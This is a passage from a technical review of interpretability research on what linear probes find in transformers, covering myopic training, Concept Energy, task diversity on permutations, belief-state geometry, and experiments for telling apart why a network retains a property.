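The results for language were different. Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on short children's stories written by GPT-4. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary ones, so they typically gave the correct token less than half as much probability. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both. These features came mostly from the direct route, as expected if the grammar of the current word helps to predict the next one. The exception was a token's position in the original story, which the training excerpts did not reveal directly. In the middle layers of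 the ordinary models, pre-caching contributed more to that feature than the direct route did.

Repeating a training run takes too much compute for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation for Gemma 2 2B. They removed one sparse autoencoder feature at a time and divided the effect on later predictions by the effect on the next prediction. Features with a very high or very low ratio more often concerned code, mathematics or the structure of the text. Surprisingly, features with a high ratio contributed less than others to a linear prediction of tokens several steps ahead. The approximation holds only close to the final weights, so it provides little evidence about how these features arose.

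### Whether the gradient comes before the probe score

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed the gradient through the training of real language models without changing it. At 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, they fitted linear probes for 12 properties, such as part of speech and the type of a named entity, and measured how much of the next-token gradient lay along the probe's directions. If the probe uses $k$ of $d$ dimensions and these contain a share $\pi$ of the gradient's squared length, the score is

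$$\log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}.$$

A probe that uses 10 of 1,000 dimensions would contain 1% of the gradient by chance. If it contains 4%, the score is 2. Following Hewitt and Liang, the researchers subtracted from this the score of a probe trained on random labels, and called the result Concept Energy.

The first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. One would expect this order if the loss caused the representation to encode the property. But the order depends on using the first peak. When the researchers instead used the point at which half the total energy had accumulated, that point came before the steepest rise for only four properties in each model.

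Probe scores usually stayed high after Concept Energy had declined. So a property can remain readable when the loss is no longer very sensitive to it, and a probe on a finished model may detect a property that mattered mainly early in training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues warn that Concept Energy does not show that a model uses a property. It also can't show what would have happened without a particular gradient, which Rofin and colleagues could test by retraining networks.

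### Training on more properties

Experiments can also vary how many tasks a network learns. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* does this with permutations, which are reorderings of the numbers 1 to $n$. The researchers chose 32 properties that a program can compute exactly, including the number of cycles and the length of the longest increasing subsequence, and split them into two pools of 16. They trained four-layer transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 properties from one pool. They then froze the transformers and fitted ridge regressions to predict all 16 properties in the other pool. They repeated this with three different splits.

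| Properties in training | Mean $R^2$ on properties left out |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.215 |
| 1 | 0.207 |
| 2 | 0.259 |
| 4 | 0.272 |
| 8 | 0.308 |
| 16 | 0.301 |

Training on one property left the others about as readable as they were with random weights. Training on eight added 0.09, a modest gain that appeared in all three splits. In a parallel experiment with tasks on whole numbers, the mean $R^2$ for transformers rose from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with sixteen. A simpler network without attention did not show this trend.

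The researchers suggest that a wider range of tasks gives a network richer internal representations. The permutation results may have a narrower explanation, because the properties constrain each other. In every permutation, each entry equals its position (a fixed point), exceeds it (an excedance) or falls below it (a deficiency), so the three counts always add up to $n$. The permutation [3, 1, 4, 2] has no fixed points, two excedances and two deficiencies. If a network has learned the first two counts and stores them linearly, a linear probe gets the third for free:

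$$\text{deficiencies} = n - \text{fixed points} - \text{excedances}.$$

The more properties a network trains on, the more often the ones left out will be related to them in this way. Separating the two explanations would require varying the relations while keeping the number of training properties fixed. The study included a similar fine-tuning experiment. After training on eight whole-number tasks, a transformer needed only 20 examples to learn to subtract 1 with 72% accuracy. Without "add 1" among the original tasks, it reached 17%. "Add 1" evidently mattered a great deal there, although removing it also reduced the number of tasks.

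All the networks were trained for the same 20,000 steps, so with sixteen properties each one got only a sixteenth of the training. This may be why the score stopped rising after eight. Probes could partly read properties the networks had not been trained on, but the networks could not report them. When asked for one, they were right at most 17% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would score 33%. This is expected, because nothing in training had connected the token that names the new property with anything in the permutation.

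### Belief states

The experiments so far tested whether a probe could find a property the researchers had picked, but for some artificial data, theory predicts which numbers a linear regression should find. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. The transformer receives only the tokens, so the best it can do is track the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities are called the belief state.

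If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that the process in state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$, then the belief after observing $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One of their example processes emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its three states are $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, and each has probability ⅓ before any tokens appear. If the first token is 1, either the process was in $S_1$ and moved to $S_R$, with probability ⅓, or it was in $S_R$, emitted a 1 and moved to $S_0$, with probability ⅙. Dividing by the total of ½ gives a belief of ⅓ for $S_0$ and ⅔ for $S_R$. If the next token is 0, the process moved either from $S_0$ to $S_1$ or from $S_R$ to $S_0$, each with probability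 ⅓, so $S_0$ and $S_1$ now each have probability ½. The same method shows that after a 0 followed by a 1, the process must be in $S_R$.

| Tokens so far | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ½ | ½ |
| 1, 0 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ | ¼ |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | ½ | 1 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next token, but different predictions for the token after that. The difference between them is therefore useless in Rofin and colleagues' sense. If a regression can still recover the three beliefs as separate points, the representation contains more than is needed to predict the next token.

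Shai and colleagues tested this on two other processes. One, called Mess3, has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal. A linear map from the transformer's 64 coordinates reproduced this fractal closely. But this is little evidence that the transformer retains useless features, because for Mess3 the next-token probabilities determine the belief state linearly. A network that represented only its own predictions would show the same fractal.

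The more informative process emits two random bits followed by a bit that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, and many share a next-token prediction. The distances between true belief states explained 95% of the variance in the distances between the regression's outputs, while the distances between next-token predictions explained 31%. The regression was fitted to the belief states, which favors them in this comparison. But if the representations had contained only next-token predictions, the regression could not have separated belief states that share a prediction.

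The regression worked only on the representations from all layers joined together. Shai and colleagues had expected some information to be lost near the output, where the network no longer needs to distinguish beliefs that lead to the same prediction.

Shai and colleagues argue that networks keep the extra information because a distinction that is irrelevant now may affect a prediction several tokens later. This argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which must carry everything they will need later in one state. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens and recompute the belief state, and Shai and colleagues concede that the theory is "much less obvious" for it. Pre-caching and shared weights would explain why a transformer keeps the information anyway, since both can produce a belief state at a position that does not need it yet. A transformer with hand-picked weights can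 solve the three-bit process perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, so the linear form is not inevitable either.

Later studies extended the theory to data with several hidden parts. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes representations that give each part its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) considers sources that influence each other and calculates how many dimensions are saved by keeping a separate belief for each source. Three sources with four hidden states each have 64 joint states, so a belief over all of them needs 63 dimensions, while three separate beliefs need 3 each, or 9 in total. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention as the mechanism that moves information between positions to build the belief.

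### Planting a hidden variable in ordinary text

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, combined belief states with a change to the training data. The language model Gemma-2-2B generated 400,000 short texts while one of eight unrelated directions shifted its representations at each token. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens, then switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a small transformer on the texts alone and probed it for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the eight directions.

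Two control models had the same architecture. One was trained on texts without nudging, and probes on it had a low $R^2$. The other was trained on texts with the same eight directions, but each switch could go to any of the other seven, not just to a neighbour. Probes on it reached an $R^2$ of 0.41, compared with 0.49 for the model trained on the ring. Most of the score therefore came from recognising which direction was active, and only about 0.08 from learning the order of the switches. Before the first switch in each text, where the order is no help, probes did equally well on this control and the ring model.

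Jerpelea then averaged the representations for each direction, using only text before the first switch so that traces of the previous direction alone could not create a ring. A circle through the eight averages in the correct order explained 38% of their variance. The correct order fitted best of all 2,520 ways to arrange eight points on a ring, but ranked in the middle in both control models. The effect is fairly small, since the mean variance explained across all arrangements is always 2/7, or 29%. But the models differed only in their training texts, so this is good evidence that the statistics of those texts shaped the representation.

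In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models that had not been trained on the process. They gave six open language models 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them new. Towards the end of the sequences, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best-layer $R^2$ of 0.83–0.99.

Part of this score did not depend on long-range structure in the input. The researchers also gave the models letters without such structure and probed for the beliefs that the full process would assign to the last 20 letters. For three of the four families of process, $R^2$ was still surprisingly high. A probe can work out much of the belief from recent letters if the model keeps them readable, and each probe had thousands of coordinates to use. For most processes, $R^2$ was higher on the real sequences,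 and the size of the difference correlated with the theory's prediction (0.59–0.86). When Balcells and colleagues edited the representation to encode a different belief, the predictions shifted to match it, and random beliefs did not produce this shift. A belief also determines the next-token probabilities, so they could not rule out that the edit worked only by changing the part of the representation that encodes those probabilities.

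### Telling the explanations apart

A network can retain an unlabeled property for at least four reasons. It may have passed the property through from the input, like the inserted letter c. The property may correlate with something else the network represents, as deficiencies do with fixed points and excedances. The task may need the property at the current position or a later one, as Conditioned Majority needs its marks. Or the property may be a by-product of weights that another position or task has shaped, like many of the useless squares in Othello. A probe on the finished network can give the same score in all four cases, but the following experiments give different results.

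| Explanation | Experiment | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed through | Probe the network with random weights, and again after training on data where the property is useless | All versions score about the same |
| Correlated | Retrain on data where the property and its correlate vary independently, with the same rule for the task | The score falls to the untrained level |
| Needed by the task | Edit the property in the trained network; to test for later use, also retrain with pre-caching blocked | The edit changes the output as expected, or blocking removes the property and harms later predictions |
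| By-product of shared weights | Give the position or task in question its own weights | The score falls there, but performance on the task does not |

Several explanations can hold at once, and training can also weaken a property that the input would otherwise have supplied, so the size of each change is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. Each version of the training needs several runs with different random seeds, because results can differ even between runs of the same version.

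The connectives in Purgał and colleagues' formula embeddings would suit such a test. Their encoder makes one vector per formula, so it has no later positions to compute features for, but its six training tasks share all its weights. Suppose a probe for implication scored 70% with random weights, 85% after training on all six tasks and 72% after training without the modus ponens task. The architecture alone would then account for the 70%, and the modus ponens task for most of the rest. To find out whether that task requires information about implication or is only correlated with it, one would add training examples in which a formula contains an implication but nothing follows from it by modus ponens, and others in which an answer follows without an implication. If the probe still scored near 85%, the next step would be to edit the implication direction as described earlier.
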